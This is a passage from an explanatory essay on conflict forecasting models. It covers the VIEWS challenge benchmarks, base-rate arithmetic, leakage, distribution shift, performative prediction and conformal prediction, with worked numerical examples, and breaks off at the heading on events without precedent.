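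The organisers compared the entries with several benchmarks, the strongest of which was Conflictology. It uses only past deaths and needs no training. It gives each of a country's last 12 known monthly death tolls a 1 in 12 chance of recurring in every month of the forecast. If a country had eight months without deaths and four months with 3, 5, 10 and 40, Conflictology gives a two-thirds chance of no deaths next month and a 1 in 12 chance of 40. One version for grid cells adds the histories of the eight surrounding cells, which makes 108 values instead of 12.

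PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, Conflictology was leading at both the country and the local level. The closest entry at the country level was a model by Randahl and Vegelius that assigns each country to a state of conflict and estimates the chances of moving to another. The closest at the local level was the tree system of Mittermaier and colleagues. The organisers had added Conflictology after the challenge began, on the advice of the scoring committee, but one team, Drauz and Becker, had entered a model with the same logic from the start. According to the summary of their model in the challenge preprint, it is by definition unable to predict any change in trend.

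By the end of the twelve months, VIEWS ranked the tree system first among the teams' entries at the local level, according to Mittermaier and colleagues. Conflictology was a benchmark, not an entry, so this ranking doesn't show that the trees overtook it. The trees did beat it in backtests for 2018 to 2023. On the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, their main model scored 0.130 in 2018 and the version of Conflictology with neighbouring cells scored 0.147. In 2022 the scores were 1.127 and 1.131.

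These gaps look tiny, partly because nearly all cells have no deaths and are easy to predict. Mittermaier and colleagues estimated that their best models beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average. To interpret this number, they simulated perfect forecasts and then spoiled some of them. Spoiling another 10% of the forecasts for violent cells worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. By that standard, 0.007 is like getting three or four more violent cells right out of every 100, or somewhat more if the forecasts also get the death tolls wrong. They conclude that the improvement is real. It still seems modest, given that the system uses about 100 variables and the benchmark is just a list of past deaths.

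The benchmarks' scores help explain why simple methods are hard to beat. Hegre and colleagues report the country-level scores below, where lower is again better.

| Year | No deaths anywhere | Last known month repeated | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
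| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

A few wars dominate the scores. Ethiopia and Ukraine produced nine of the ten largest errors for the forecast of no deaths. That forecast still did better than Conflictology in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Repeating the last month with data failed badly in 2023, probably because that month was October 2022, just before a peace deal in Ethiopia. The method therefore projected the war's final month across all of 2023. Conflictology also used that month, but gave it only a 1 in 12 chance of recurring.

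The challenge period suited methods that rely on the past. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives deaths for August 2024 to July 2025, almost the same twelve months as the challenge. The highest totals were about 57,000 in Ukraine, 17,000 in Israel and Palestine, 15,000 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 11,000 in Sudan. Fighting had already begun in all these places when the teams made their forecasts. Conflictology's lead is therefore good evidence that complex models add little when large wars continue, but weak evidence about how they perform when a new war starts.

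An earlier VIEWS competition asked entrants to predict changes in deaths from October 2020 to March 2021, which is harder than predicting the level. A forecast of no change beat most of the entries on common measures. But Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, wrote that models could learn to predict changes better than a baseline, and that an ensemble of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. These findings are compatible because some models did beat the baseline and the results depend heavily on the measure used. Deaths stay at zero in most places, so a forecast of no change is usually exactly right, while a model that tries to predict escalation is penalised for every false alarm. But a constant forecast is no use to someone who wants to know whether a conflict will get worse,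 so the organisers also used a measure that rewards predicting the right direction of change.

### Why recent deaths are so informative

Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, argue that models based on recent deaths do well because of how violence works. An attack provokes retaliation, which provokes another attack. Armed groups need weeks to resupply and plan, so fighting comes in waves. The simplest autoregressive model, meaning one that predicts an outcome from its own past values, is

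yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the level of violence this month, ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and εₜ is an unpredictable shock. If ρ is 0.8, a shock that adds 100 to the level this month adds an expected 80 next month and 64 the month after. National income can't explain these monthly changes because its value is the same in every month of the year, though it may help to explain why one country has more violence than another.

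They tested this on about 50 countries, using random forests to predict deaths one month ahead from 2018 to 2024. One model used only past deaths, and another also used national income, population, regime type and ethnic diversity. Their average errors on a logarithmic scale were 0.572 and 0.571, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the logarithms are natural, both models' predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.8. Results were similar for forecasts three and six months ahead.

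A third model, described as using only structural features, had an error of 0.742, about 30% higher. But its inputs did include some conflict history, the total deaths over the previous year, and that total was its most important variable. National income and the other slow-moving indicators would presumably have done even worse by themselves.

Research on wars between states had reached a similar result almost a decade earlier. In *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), the best model used only the pattern of past conflicts between countries, and adding other variables usually made its predictions worse. Even that model scored only slightly over 7% on a measure that combines precision and recall, where a perfect score is 100%. The paper suggests that either noise in the data makes accurate prediction difficult or researchers have missed a major cause of war.

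Other evidence suggests that data beyond recent death counts can help. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2019) predicted violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest local data. It concludes that violence is "not simply autoregressive", because detailed histories of different types of violence worked best. Rich social and economic data were also a good substitute for those histories. The apparent conflict with Chadefaux and Schincariol comes from a difference in tasks. Local data on hundreds of risk factors can show which districts are dangerous over a year, even though a handful of national indicators can't show which month will be worse than the last.

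News text may add predictive information beyond conflict history. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) trains two language models on news about particular pairs of opponents, including their actions short of violence, to predict whether the conflict between them will escalate, calm down or stay level. It reports better results than models based on conflict history. If this holds up, it would be important, because autoregressive models are worst at predicting changes of direction. But the larger of the two language models, Mistral 7B, came out in 2023, so its original training text may have already included the outcomes of some earlier conflicts.

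### Predicting the onset of violence

This success in predicting continuing wars doesn't automatically carry over to predicting new ones. Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of deaths, and they warn that their findings may not apply to new conflicts in peaceful countries, where a history of zero deaths contains no signal. Conflictology would give such a country a 100% chance of staying at peace.

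Bazzi and colleagues hoped to show that richer data would solve this problem. They applied a range of machine learning methods to two decades of detailed records of violence and hundreds of annual risk factors. The models reliably identified places where violence was high and persistent, but they were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. Bazzi and colleagues concluded that even these best-case data were not enough for a workable early-warning system.

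Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose that violence breaks out in 1% of peaceful places in a given period. A model catches 80% of the outbreaks, which is its recall or sensitivity, and correctly gives no alarm in 95% of the places that stay peaceful, which is its specificity. Among 10,000 places, there will be 100 outbreaks, and the model will catch 80 of them. It will also give false alarms in 5% of the other 9,900 places, or 495. The share of alarms that are right is

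80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

So about six out of seven alarms will be false, although the model sounds accurate. For half of the alarms to be right without the model missing more outbreaks, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.2%.

Now suppose the same model covers places where violence occurs in 10% of cases. In 10,000 cases, it would catch 800 of the 1,000 outbreaks and give 450 false alarms, so 64% of its alarms would be right. This probably explains in part why Scognamillo, the UNDP official, finds models useful only once conflict is under way. In a province with several battles a month, a user can plan around the number that ACLED's CAST predicts even if it is somewhat wrong. In a peaceful province, CAST would have to identify the rare month when battles occur.

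A 14% chance is still 14 times the base rate, and whether that makes it useful depends on the costs. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, account for this by asking how many interventions would minimise the total cost of conflict and prevention. If an intervention stops an outbreak half the time, acting on a 14% alarm prevents a war in about 7% of cases, so it is worth the money if a war costs more than about 14 times as much as the intervention. A mediation effort could easily meet that condition, but evacuating a city probably would not.

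Mueller and Rauh also make the best case for optimism about forecasting onset itself. They use over 4 million newspaper articles, which software sorts into topics by finding words that tend to appear together. Each topic's share of a country's news becomes a variable that, unlike national income, can change from month to month. A random forest combines these shares with the country's conflict history. In an earlier version of the work, they report that the hard cases can be forecast even with few examples to learn from.

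Their random forest captures interactions like those described above. The trees tend to split on past violence first and on news topics afterwards, so the same topic can affect the prediction differently in a country that has been at peace for decades and in one that has just stopped fighting. Several topics were associated with a lower risk of conflict, and these became more important in the hard cases. In peaceful countries, then, it may be as much of a warning when ordinary news disappears as when alarming news appears.

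This contradicts Bazzi and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Mueller and Rauh forecast for whole countries using a source that reacts quickly, while Bazzi and colleagues forecast for districts using annual risk factors. News would be less helpful for districts because newspapers mostly cover national events and report little about many localities, as *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* points out. A model that combines 15 news topics with conflict history also took part in the VIEWS challenge. PRIO did not name it among the leaders in February 2025, but the main score gave so much weight to the largest wars that a model could gain very little from predicting several small onsets well.

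Scognamillo's verdict therefore seems right about forecasts that people treat as reliable warnings, but too strong if it means that models provide no information about conflict onset. Models can probably identify countries where the risk is well above normal, but most of those countries will stay at peace in any given year.

### Two ways a model can look better than it is

Some of the strongest published results on predicting the onset of civil war came from several studies that found complex machine learning models far better than logistic regression. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University re-examined these studies in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) and traced the advantage to data leakage from the test cases. When they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

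One of the errors involved missing data. Many countries at risk of war don't publish reliable economic statistics, so researchers use software to estimate the missing values from the rest of the dataset. In one study, they did this for the training and test cases together. Suppose a test country has no income figure and later has a civil war. If the software estimates its income from similar cases, and counts having had a war as a similarity, it will give the country an income typical of countries at war. The model then appears to predict the war from poverty, when the estimate of poverty came partly from the war. Complex models benefit more from this leaked information because they are better at finding faint patterns.

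Trees can still beat logistic regression. Mittermaier and colleagues found a large advantage for trees on a different task, predicting monthly deaths in small cells, where there are far more cases to learn from. They also restricted the training data to what forecasters would have had at the time. Even so, a large advantage for a complex model is a reason to check for leakage before accepting the result.

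Commercial backtests are harder to check, because outsiders seldom see the data or the failures. A backtest of the war-risk index from Verisk, an American company that sells risk analysis to insurers, gave 66% for Iran. That looks like a success after the American strikes of February 2026, but to judge it, a buyer would need to know how many other countries scored as high. If 30 countries had scored 66% and only two had gone to war, the index would have been badly wrong, because those scores implied about 20 wars. A buyer would also need to know whether Verisk settled the index's formula before or after the strikes, and whether it would have publicised the backtest if the figure for Iran had been 6%. Publishing dated forecasts for every country at once would answer most of these questions.

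### What theory adds

If past violence predicts future violence so well, it is unclear what forecasters gain from decades of research into the causes of war. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis argued in 2020 that theory can improve forecasts, Andreas Beger and two colleagues disputed their results the next year, and Blair and Sambanis replied. Mittermaier and Gottwick revisited the question in 2026 with a test on communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria.

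One main explanation for communal violence emphasises the environment, especially drought and competition for land and water. The other emphasises governance, including whether people trust local governments and traditional leaders. Mittermaier and Gottwick trained random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 to predict where communal violence would occur in each quarter of 2020. Adding variables for either explanation improved on a basic model that used only population density and night-time lights, and the environmental variables helped more. Once the model included conflict history, neither set of variables made any real difference. Running the same model twice often changed the score by more than adding either set did.

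Drought and distrust can matter even when measuring them adds little to a model's predictions. Suppose that distrust of local officials causes clashes in a district year after year. The model's data already include the clashes, so a survey of distrust would add little information. Mittermaier and Gottwick argue that past conflict stands in for its own causes in this way. They are therefore suspicious of studies that support a theory by showing that its variables improve a model, since the improvement may appear only because the model lacked a good conflict history.

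They suggest using Shapley values to look inside a full model instead. These divide a forecast among the variables by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could enter the model. Suppose the forecast risk is 2% with neither drought nor distrust, 3% with drought alone, 5% with distrust alone and 10% with both. Drought adds 1 point if it enters first and 5 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 3 points. Distrust adds 3 or 7, so its share is 5. The two shares add up to the full rise of 8 points, including the part that arises only when both are present.

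In the West African model, governance influenced the forecasts significantly more than the environment did, the reverse of what the models without conflict history had suggested. Trust in local government and in traditional leaders had the most influence among the governance variables for the first quarter of 2020. But Shapley values describe how a model arrives at its forecasts, and the model could be wrong. If the survey data on trust were more accurate than the satellite data on drought, governance would look more important than it is.

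Part of the disagreement is about what forecasts are for. Someone deciding where to send food next month needs the best estimate of risk and can ignore the causes, but preventing the violence requires knowing what to change, which a list of past deaths doesn't show. Chadefaux and Schincariol see an advantage in forecasts based on recent violence, because they give governments a reason only to prepare. A forecast based on national income or regime type can encourage governments to intervene based on a causal claim that may be false.

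Theory could matter most for predicting onset, when there is no past violence to serve as a proxy for its causes. Mittermaier and Gottwick think models with a broader set of variables could detect warning signs of onset, while Chadefaux and Schincariol reply that structural variables have a poor record even on first onsets. The West African test can't settle this disagreement because it scored all the cells together, and most of the correct predictions probably came from cells with a history of violence. A better test would use only cells that had been at peace for years, but few of those turn violent in any one quarter, so a clear answer would take a long time.

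## How a change in conditions breaks a trained model

A test that takes years has a further problem, because the causes of violence may change while researchers wait for the results. Mittermaier and colleagues note that geopolitical shifts can alter the patterns of risk and limit what past data can teach. To see what exactly can change, let x stand for a model's inputs, such as protests, prices and past deaths in a district, and let y stand for the outcome. The probability of any combination of the two breaks down in two ways:

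P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common the inputs are, and P(y) is the base rate of the outcome. A forecasting model estimates P(y | x), the probability of violence (y) given the inputs (x).

### Inputs, base rates and relations

In an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), does not. Suppose a war abroad doubles the price of bread in districts where it had never risen by more than 30% in a year. A given price rise may carry the same risk as before, so a model that had learned the whole relation would stay accurate. But the training data contain no price rises this large. A decision tree whose last split is at a price rise of 25% gives the same forecast for a rise of 100% as for a rise of 26%.

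In a base-rate shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Outbreaks become rarer or more common, but the ones that happen are preceded by the same signs. Base rates in politics do change. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counted 35 new episodes of instability worldwide from 1965 to 1974 but only 17 from 1995 to 2003, although the number of countries had grown.

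Suppose that governments ban an opposition party before 60% of outbreaks, and also in 10% of the cases where no outbreak follows. If the base rate is 10%, the probability of an outbreak after a ban is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. If the base rate falls to 1%, it is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.099), or about 6%. A model trained in the more violent period would still give 40%. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct this:

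new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

People often don't correct a model for the conditions where they use it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that informs decisions about whom to hold before trial. Its developers built it using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there and courts detain too many people.

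In concept drift, P(y | x) changes because the same signs come to mean something different. A base-rate shift also changes P(y | x), but it multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case, so a single correction factor can fix the model's predictions. Concept drift can't be corrected this way, because one sign may come to indicate more danger while another comes to indicate none. Changes in measurement can also cause concept drift. For example, five reported clashes a month may indicate less violence after a news agency opens a bureau nearby, because a larger share of clashes is then reported.

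Suppose that 30% of protests in a country used to lead to violence, until a reform took live ammunition away from the police and cut the figure to 10%. A model that still gives 30% has an expected Brier score of

0.1 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.049 + 0.081 = 0.13

A recalibrated model that gives 10% has an expected score of

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

The difference of 0.04 is the square of the model's error of 20 percentage points. Before the reform, when 30% was the right forecast, the model's expected score was 0.21. Because rare violence is easier to predict, the score improves to 0.13 after the reform, even though the model is now out of date. Someone who tracked only the raw score would conclude that the model had got better.

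### The Political Instability Task Force model

Goldstone and colleagues made the best-known attempt to forecast instability with a simple formula. They built the formula for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the CIA funded to study why states fail. They wanted to predict, two years ahead, the onset of civil wars, genocides and what they called adverse regime changes, such as a coup against a democracy or the collapse of a central government.

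They matched each of 117 past onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year, and looked for variables that separated the two groups. They had expected to need a complex model, but one with just four variables did as well as anything else they tried, including neural networks. The variables were regime type, infant mortality relative to the world average, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy with factionalism, where polarized blocs compete without compromise.

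Goldstone and colleagues then tested how well an analyst who had the model in 1994 could have predicted instability. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the formula using only earlier data and ranked the world's stable countries by risk. Instability began 21 times, and in 18 of those cases (86%) the country had been in the top fifth of the ranking. The top fifth also included 233 cases in which no instability began, so only about 7% of the countries flagged this way became unstable. This was still about four times the base rate of 1.7%.

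In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time, peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the original test, and was relatively poor in the years that followed. They found that the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 did not fully explain the decline. The uprisings were a likely explanation because they broke out in autocracies, which the original model rated as much less prone to instability than factional partial democracies. The odds of instability in a factional partial democracy were about 37 times those in an otherwise identical full autocracy, so if the partial democracy had a 20% risk, the autocracy's would be about 0.7%. They conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

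Another possible explanation is that the test data helped determine which variables went into the model. Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the weights each year without using later data, but they had already chosen the four variables from many candidates, using data that included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. Variables chosen that way will look better in the test period than later, even if conditions stay the same. Chance could also explain a drop. A model that catches 80% of onsets on average will catch about 17 out of 21, with a standard deviation of nearly 2, so a fall from 18 to 15 between two decades would be weak evidence that the model had become less accurate.

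I think real change is still the better explanation for at least part of the decline, because Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in attempts to predict nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict.

They also warn against treating good predictions as proof of a theory. Goldstone and colleagues concluded from their results that political institutions are more important predictors of instability than economic conditions or geography, but a model whose accuracy varies this much between periods is weak support for a general claim about why states fail.

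### Sudden breaks and slow decay

The decline of the Task Force model took years to establish, but in the spring of 2020, models in ordinary commercial use failed within days. Lockdowns emptied the roads, so traffic models based on the hour and the day of the week predicted rush hours that didn't happen. Retailers' demand models, trained on years of steady sales, underestimated how much toilet paper people would buy. Google reported that traffic fell by up to half worldwide, and that it changed the model that predicts arrival times in Google Maps to prioritize data from the previous two to four weeks. This was pure concept drift, because a Monday morning in April 2020 had the same hour and day-of-week inputs as any other Monday morning but much less traffic. Checking those inputs could not have revealed the problem.

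Other models hardly decay. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) followed forecasts of processor and memory use on a set of computers. The error was usually fairly constant, but on some machines it rose slowly, and one series changed drastically and later returned to its old pattern. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) looked for decay in two AI weather models, FCN3 and GraphCast, whose training data ended in 2016 and 2017. Their errors varied from year to year but did not rise consistently afterwards. The errors of HRES, a conventional weather forecast, varied in a similar way, which suggests that some years are harder to predict. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same even when the climate shifts, but no comparable laws determine how people will respond to a new tax.

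Elections fall somewhere in between. *The Geometry of Alliances* (2026) models how votes transfer between the two rounds of French elections, with one parameter for the incumbent's advantage. The best value of this parameter was much higher in 2024, when the president dissolved an assembly that voters had elected only two years before. The paper uses a value close to the best one, on the grounds that voters would probably stick with people they had recently chosen for five years, and gets about 90% of results right. Ignoring incumbency altogether gives about 85%, so misjudging its effect would have reduced accuracy, but not disastrously. However, the paper appeared after the election, when it was easier to see why incumbency would matter more.

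Japan's 2009 election was a bigger break, since the party that had governed almost without interruption since 1955 lost in a landslide. *Forecasting Japanese elections* (2026) presents a model built from decision trees, which is more flexible than the older formula it is compared with. For elections up to 2009, the new model had a lower average error, at 4.41 against 4.78. But it forecast the unusual 2009 election badly, which was enough to cancel its advantage on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, where both models scored 5.80.

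A model can stay accurate through an abrupt change if its inputs are recent enough to reflect that change. In 2024 Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate for president less than four months before the vote. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) reports that two models using polls from a week before the election matched the result in all 44 states they covered. The researchers made the comparison after the election, and most states are easy to predict, but the models didn't have to predict how voters would react to a new candidate because voters had already told the pollsters. Models that forecast coups don't have this kind of input, because pollsters can't ask army officers whether they plan to take part.

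Language models may also become less accurate when conditions change, but leakage of test answers into their training text makes this hard to establish. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulate countries' votes at the United Nations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each type of vote equal weight, was 0.675 for votes before its training cutoff in October 2023 and 0.528 for later ones. World politics may have changed, or the training text may have covered the earlier votes. The model showed no similar drop when predicting whether a draft resolution would pass, so the loss of accuracy depended on the task.

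*The Currents of Conflict* reports that its model predicted armed conflict less accurately for April 2015. Falling violence in northeastern Nigeria explains only part of this loss, because the model also missed fighting that spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan. The paper argues that the retreat of the armed group Boko Haram was a short-term trend and that the long-term danger in Nigeria remained. If so, a modeller who treated the quiet months as a permanent change would have removed a warning that was still needed.

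### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can change the conditions they describe. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could never forecast the economy from statistics and economic theory alone, because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Let f be the forecast probability of an event and R(f) the frequency of the event once people have reacted to the forecast. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so if R is continuous, there must be some f for which R(f) = f, and that forecast is accurate even after people react to it.

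Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research that extends this idea to machine learning. A model has parameters θ, and deploying it produces data with a distribution D(θ), which depends on the model. A model with parameters θ* is at a stable point if

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*))

where Risk is the model's average loss. In other words, if you deploy the model, collect the data that result and train it again, you get the same model back.

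Suppose an agency publishes the risk of unrest in a certain kind of district, and the government sends mediators in proportion to that risk. If the forecast is zero, unrest breaks out in 40% of these districts. Each percentage point added to the forecast lowers that rate by half a point, so the rate under forecast f is R(f) = 0.4 − 0.5f. The agency first publishes 40%, based on data from before it published anything. The mediators arrive and the rate falls to 20%. The agency retrains and publishes 20%, fewer mediators go, and the rate rises to 30%. The next forecasts are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they eventually settle at about 26.7%, the stable point where the forecast equals the resulting rate.

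If the government reacts more strongly, retraining can make the forecasts worse. Suppose that R(f) = 0.6 − 1.5f for forecasts below 40%. The stable point is 24%, but if an agency first forecasts 30% and then uses each observed rate as its next forecast, the rates will be 15%, 37.5%, 3.75% and about 54%. Each correction overshoots the stable point by more than the one before.

A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges:

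ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ ÷ γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is met when a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. The first government, with an ε of 0.5, meets the condition, but the second, with an ε of 1.5, does not.

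A forecast that isn't stable can score better than one that is. In the first example, the stable forecast of 26.7% has an expected Brier score of about 0.196. If the agency exaggerated and published 32.5%, unrest would fall to about 23.8% and the score would improve to about 0.189, because rarer unrest is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Here steering prevents violence, but a forecaster could also improve the score by frightening a regime into mass arrests that make unrest rarer.

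The example also shows how prevention can make a correct warning look false. The first forecast of 40% was right about what would happen without mediators, but anyone who compared it with the 20% that followed would say the agency had exaggerated. In *The Hard Problem of Conflict Forecasting*, Wannefors (2026) tried to model prevention directly. She trained one model on risk factors and another on the same factors plus signs of restraint, such as agreements and resilience in society. Both used data from 1990 to 2021 and were tested on onsets from January 2022 to January 2026. In her preliminary results, adding the prevention variables did not improve the predictions, but combining the two models gave the fewest wrong predictions of onset. Some of the combination's false alarms were early, since conflict broke out later.

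Regimes' existing behavior lends some support to Scognamillo's worry that forecasts will tempt them to crack down. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, studied detentions of dissidents in China from 1998 to 2014 and found that dates around which protesters might coordinate appeared to account for more than 20% of them. Those dates are known without AI, but a government that arrests people ahead of them might well do the same when a model predicts a high risk of protest. The arrests would then distort the data used to retrain the model. If police seal off a square because a model predicted a protest there, the next training set will contain all the signs of a protest but no protest. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) show in a theoretical model that preventive repression makes protest less predictable.

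Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, gives the example of a predicted North Korean strike. If South Korea, Japan and the United States put warships on alert in response, North Korea and China might treat the alert as a provocation, and their countermeasures could make war more likely.

Keeping a forecast secret limits how many people can react to it. The Economist reports that the International Organization for Migration, a UN body, predicted that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people in Somalia over three months, but published the forecast with reduced geographic detail. Forecasts can draw unwelcome attention to people who have just become vulnerable. But a less detailed map is less useful to aid workers, and a secret forecast still changes the outcome if the government receiving it acts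 on it.

Backtests can't measure any of these effects if nobody was acting on the forecasts in the past. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves this for a simple model of financial markets. Let the outcome be μ + βA + noise, where A is the action people take because of the forecast and β is the effect of that action. (This β is different from the one in the theorem above.) If A was always zero, the historical data are the same whatever β is. The paper also proves that the model with the lowest error on past data can have a higher error than another model once enough people use it. Its solution is to vary the action at random and measure the response. For conflict forecasts, this would mean choosing by lottery which threatened districts get mediators. That might be defensible when there are too few mediators for every district, but would be hard to justify otherwise.

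### Retraining and models that adapt fast

The usual response to a shift is to retrain the model on recent data. How well this works depends on the size of the change. In the protest example, the outdated forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.04. An estimate based only on n protests since the reform has an expected squared error of 0.09 ÷ n, so three new protests are enough to do better on average. But if the reform had cut the rate only from 30% to 25%, the outdated forecast would have a squared error of 0.0025, and the agency would need more than 75 new protests to improve on it. With fewer, the new estimate would mostly reflect chance. In Goldstone and colleagues' data, instability began only two or three times a year worldwide, so a model retrained on the last five years would have about a dozen onsets to learn from.

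Long-range forecasts adapt even more slowly. A model that forecasts 14 months ahead gets its first complete example of the new relation 14 months after conditions change. Updating the inputs is quicker, but the forecast still changes only after events do. PRIO (2025) reported that the VIEWS projection of deaths in Sudan in 2026 had more than doubled within a month as security there deteriorated. The new projection was still lower than the roughly 7,200 deaths that UCDP had recorded there so far in 2025.

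Simple models that follow recent outcomes adapt faster, which may be one reason autoregressive models match or beat complex ones in Chadefaux and Schincariol's tests. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared several models on GDELT's counts of fighting initiated by Israel, before and after the escalation of October 2023. Afterwards, the simplest model moved its predicted range up to the new level. The models that learned more complex representations tended to widen their ranges instead, so they raised fewer alerts even when fighting was unusually heavy. This makes sense, because outcomes seldom fall outside a range wide enough to include both peace and war, and such a range is seldom useful. However, the result comes from one series, from a source with known errors.

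Fast adaptation can make a forecast overreact to a brief lull. A persistence baseline, which repeats the last month's death toll, stops predicting war deaths after a single quiet month. Conflictology, which draws on the last 12 months, adapts more slowly. Three months after a peace deal, it still gives a 75% chance to one of the war's monthly death tolls. How fast a model should adapt depends, as in northeastern Nigeria in 2015, on whether the quiet will last, and past death counts often aren't enough to predict that.

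### Drift monitoring

Monitoring is meant to show when a model needs retraining. Checking the inputs can reveal an input shift before any outcomes are known, but concept drift can be detected only from outcomes. The raw Brier score can mislead, as the protest example showed. Comparing forecasts with observed frequencies is better, but it takes time. After ten protests, the agency would expect three violent ones at the old rate and one at the new rate. But even if nothing had changed, there would be a 15% chance of seeing one or none. After 20 protests, the chance of seeing two or fewer at the old rate is about 4%, so a count that low is decent evidence of a change. In a country with five large protests a year, 20 protests take four years.

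A rising rate of false alarms is another common signal. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tracked this rate to monitor a model that detects attacks on industrial equipment. Recalibrating the model was enough when only the inputs had drifted, but the model had to be retrained when the equipment's configuration had changed. On one later dataset, recalibration kept the false-alarm rate at its target level while the model's prediction errors grew, so monitoring that rate alone would have made the model seem more reliable than it was.

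In politics, a false alarm is also harder to interpret. The model may be out of date, mediators may have prevented the predicted violence, or the violence may still be coming. Retraining is the right response only if the model is out of date. An agency that retrained after successful prevention would teach the model that the warning signs were harmless.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantees

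Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It puts a range around a forecast, with a guarantee about how often the range will contain the truth. Suppose that a model has made 99 past forecasts. Rank their errors from smallest to largest, and use the 90th as the margin on either side of the next forecast. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. In general,

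P(y is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted rate of misses, here 10%. The model can be badly wrong about how conflict works and the guarantee still holds, although the ranges will be wide.

The guarantee does require exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. A distribution shift breaks this assumption. If 40% of errors exceed the old margin after a coup, the range contains the true value only 60% of the time, and the user can't tell this from the calculation. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 5% of countries are at war, the ranges can miss the true value for all of them and still contain it for 95% of countries.

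In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to UCDP's monthly data. They sorted each country's months into peace, escalation, war and de-escalation. Months are not exchangeable because war tends to follow war, so the researchers made the weaker assumption that two histories are equally likely if they start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition. They calibrated the method on data through 2024 and forecast up to six months ahead. Across 86 countries, the predicted sets contained the true sequence at close to the target rate.

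This is a good result, but the weaker assumption still requires the chances of moving between states to stay constant. If a peace deal halves the chance of a relapse, the old transitions no longer represent the new ones. Basarkar and colleagues also mention adaptive versions that adjust the confidence level as results come in. These widen the ranges after misses, so coverage can return to its target in the long run, but the misses come just after the break, when a reliable range would be most useful.

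The 86 countries also exclude those that had spent almost all their time in one state. When Basarkar and colleagues tried the method on Sweden, which had been at peace for all 420 months in the calibration data, the predicted set contained many sequences ending in conflict. The set looked much the same with only six months of data. Because the method can compare rearrangements of a history only if the history contains some variety, 35 years of peace provided almost no useful information.

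### Events without precedent

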